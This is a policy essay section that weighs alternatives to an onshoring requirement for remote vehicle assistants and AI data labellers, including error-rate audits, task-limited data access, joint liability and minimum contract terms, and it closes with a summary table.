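An exam also can't show whether someone is sober or awake on a particular night. A November 2024 draft of the German ordinance, published by the European Commission (2024), would have required the control station to test a driver's breath for alcohol before a trip and monitor the driver's attention throughout it. A regulator could require similar equipment abroad and inspect its records.

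### Error rates and audits

Published error rates would show whether people at each site give good answers. Companies already collect much of the information needed to calculate these rates. May Mobility searches a database of remote sessions for ones its staff could have handled better, Tesla audits selected sessions every week, and Waymo checks samples of its assistants' work.

May Mobility declined to publish how often its staff intervene, partly because companies don't measure this in a standard way and comparisons could be misleading. That is a good reason for a regulator to set common definitions before requiring publication, but it doesn't justify permanent secrecy. Waymo says the number of requests its cars make per mile could give competitors insight into its engineering progress. A regulator could keep that rate private and still publish the share of answers that were wrong at each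 site.

Independent reviewers could judge a random sample of answers without knowing which country each came from. Companies shouldn't count only the mistakes they happen to notice, because that would make a site that looked harder for errors appear worse.

A review like this would cost much less than moving the jobs. Distinguishing an error rate of one in 1,000 from two in 1,000 would require reviewing 47,000 answers. At a minute each, that would take about 783 hours and cost about $30,000 at American wages. If two reviewers each spent five minutes on every answer, it would cost about $300,000, compared with more than $10 million a year for moving Waymo's Philippine posts. Detecting differences in rare, dangerous errors would require a larger sample and cost more.

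Independent audits could check that companies report these figures honestly and follow their own safety and security rules. The regulator should choose the site and date, because otherwise a company that hires its own auditor can prepare its best centre for the visit. The auditors should also interview workers in confidence. In Germany, the federal motor authority can inspect remote driving operations itself and demand access to the software and algorithms.

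### Limits on what overseers can see

Giving workers access only to what each task requires would reduce insider misuse in any country. Motional's assistants can use the car's outside sensors and cameras, but not its interior cameras or microphones. Zoox says its assistants can't see riders' personal information. After a session ends, May Mobility doesn't keep the raw data it streamed to assistants. All three companies' assistants are in the United States, but the same restrictions would work in the Philippines.

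An auditor could test the restrictions by logging in with an ordinary assistant's account and trying to open data that the job doesn't require. Good records also help identify someone who misuses permitted access. Interiano says that Aurora starts recording as soon as an assistant opens its tools, and that it links each session to the assistant's user ID.

These limits work less well when the job requires looking at private material. Someone who labels footage from smart glasses has to see some of it, even if software blurs faces first. Extra restrictions based on country, like those in the Justice Department's bulk data rule, make sense where a hostile government could pressure workers.

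### Liability and minimum terms

Joint liability would let an injured person recover full damages from either the developer or the outsourcing firm. Suppose a labelling failure causes $10 million in harm and the outsourcing firm has only $1 million. If only that firm is liable, the victim is left $9 million short and the developer has little financial reason to pay for more careful work. With joint liability, the victim can collect the full amount from the developer at home, and the developer can then try to recover a share from the outsourcing firm.

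Several governments have adopted or proposed something similar for vehicles. In Germany, the keeper of a remotely driven vehicle is liable even without fault, according to *Fernlenk-Verordnung ermöglicht teleoperiertes Fahren* by the law firm CMS. Germany's transport ministry also requires the vehicle's insurance to cover the remote driver's liability, and the keeper must give driving data to people who need it for a claim. In Britain, the Law Commission recommended compensation without proof of fault. H.R. 8870, the federal truck bill with the location clause, would give the manufacturer most of a human driver's duties, according to Sidley.

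A regulator could check that a developer has enough insurance or assets at home to pay a claim, but that wouldn't make an assistant in Manila testify. Legislators could reduce this problem by requiring the developer to keep complete records and make overseas staff available for questioning. If the developer didn't, a court could presume that the overseer had made a mistake. A victim could then win without the testimony, though investigators might still not find out what had happened.

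Minimum terms in suppliers' contracts would address mistakes that come from exhaustion, impossible deadlines or fear of speaking up. A developer could require paid training, hourly pay, limits on shifts and protection for people who report a problem. It wouldn't have to wait for a new law in the worker's country. The German ordinance already sets some rules of this kind for remote drivers, who must follow limits on driving hours and can't control two vehicles at once.

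Doubling the salaries of the 5,000 Kenyan labellers would cost about $21 million a year with the added half, a tenth of the cost of moving the work to the United States. Higher pay alone might not improve accuracy, so the developer might get better labels by spending some of the money on training and more time per task.

Philippine workers are asking for minimum terms too. Ramos, a Thomson Reuters Foundation reporter, writes that the outsourcing workers' network BIEN supports House Bill 8189, which proposes a standard entry-level wage and a living wage for the industry. BIEN also wants protection for labour rights to come before retraining for jobs that AI may change.

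Auditors could compare login records with payslips to find unpaid hours, and ask workers privately whether anyone had lost work after complaining. Workers should also have the right to enforce the terms themselves, because the developer may ignore a breach that saves it money.

None of the substitutes would let American police arrest someone in Manila, and all of them depend on a regulator with the staff and legal power to check compliance. For most of the harms, though, they address the cause more directly than an onshoring requirement does.

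| Harm | Effect of an onshoring requirement | Best substitute | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | Removes the longest routes but allows slow domestic connections | A latency limit, with lower speeds when delay exceeds it | Timed tests and connection logs |
| Poor judgement | No proven improvement | Task-specific licences and published error rates | Blind review of random answers from each site |
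| Missing context | Helps with domestic content but can make decisions about foreign content worse | Language and dialect tests, with posts sent to reviewers who pass | Error rates by language and dialect |
| Insider misuse | Makes investigation and arrest easier but doesn't remove the opportunity | Access limited by task | Test accounts and access logs |
| No one answerable | Makes it easier to inspect sites and compel testimony | Joint liability and a duty to keep records | Proof of insurance or assets, and inspection of records |
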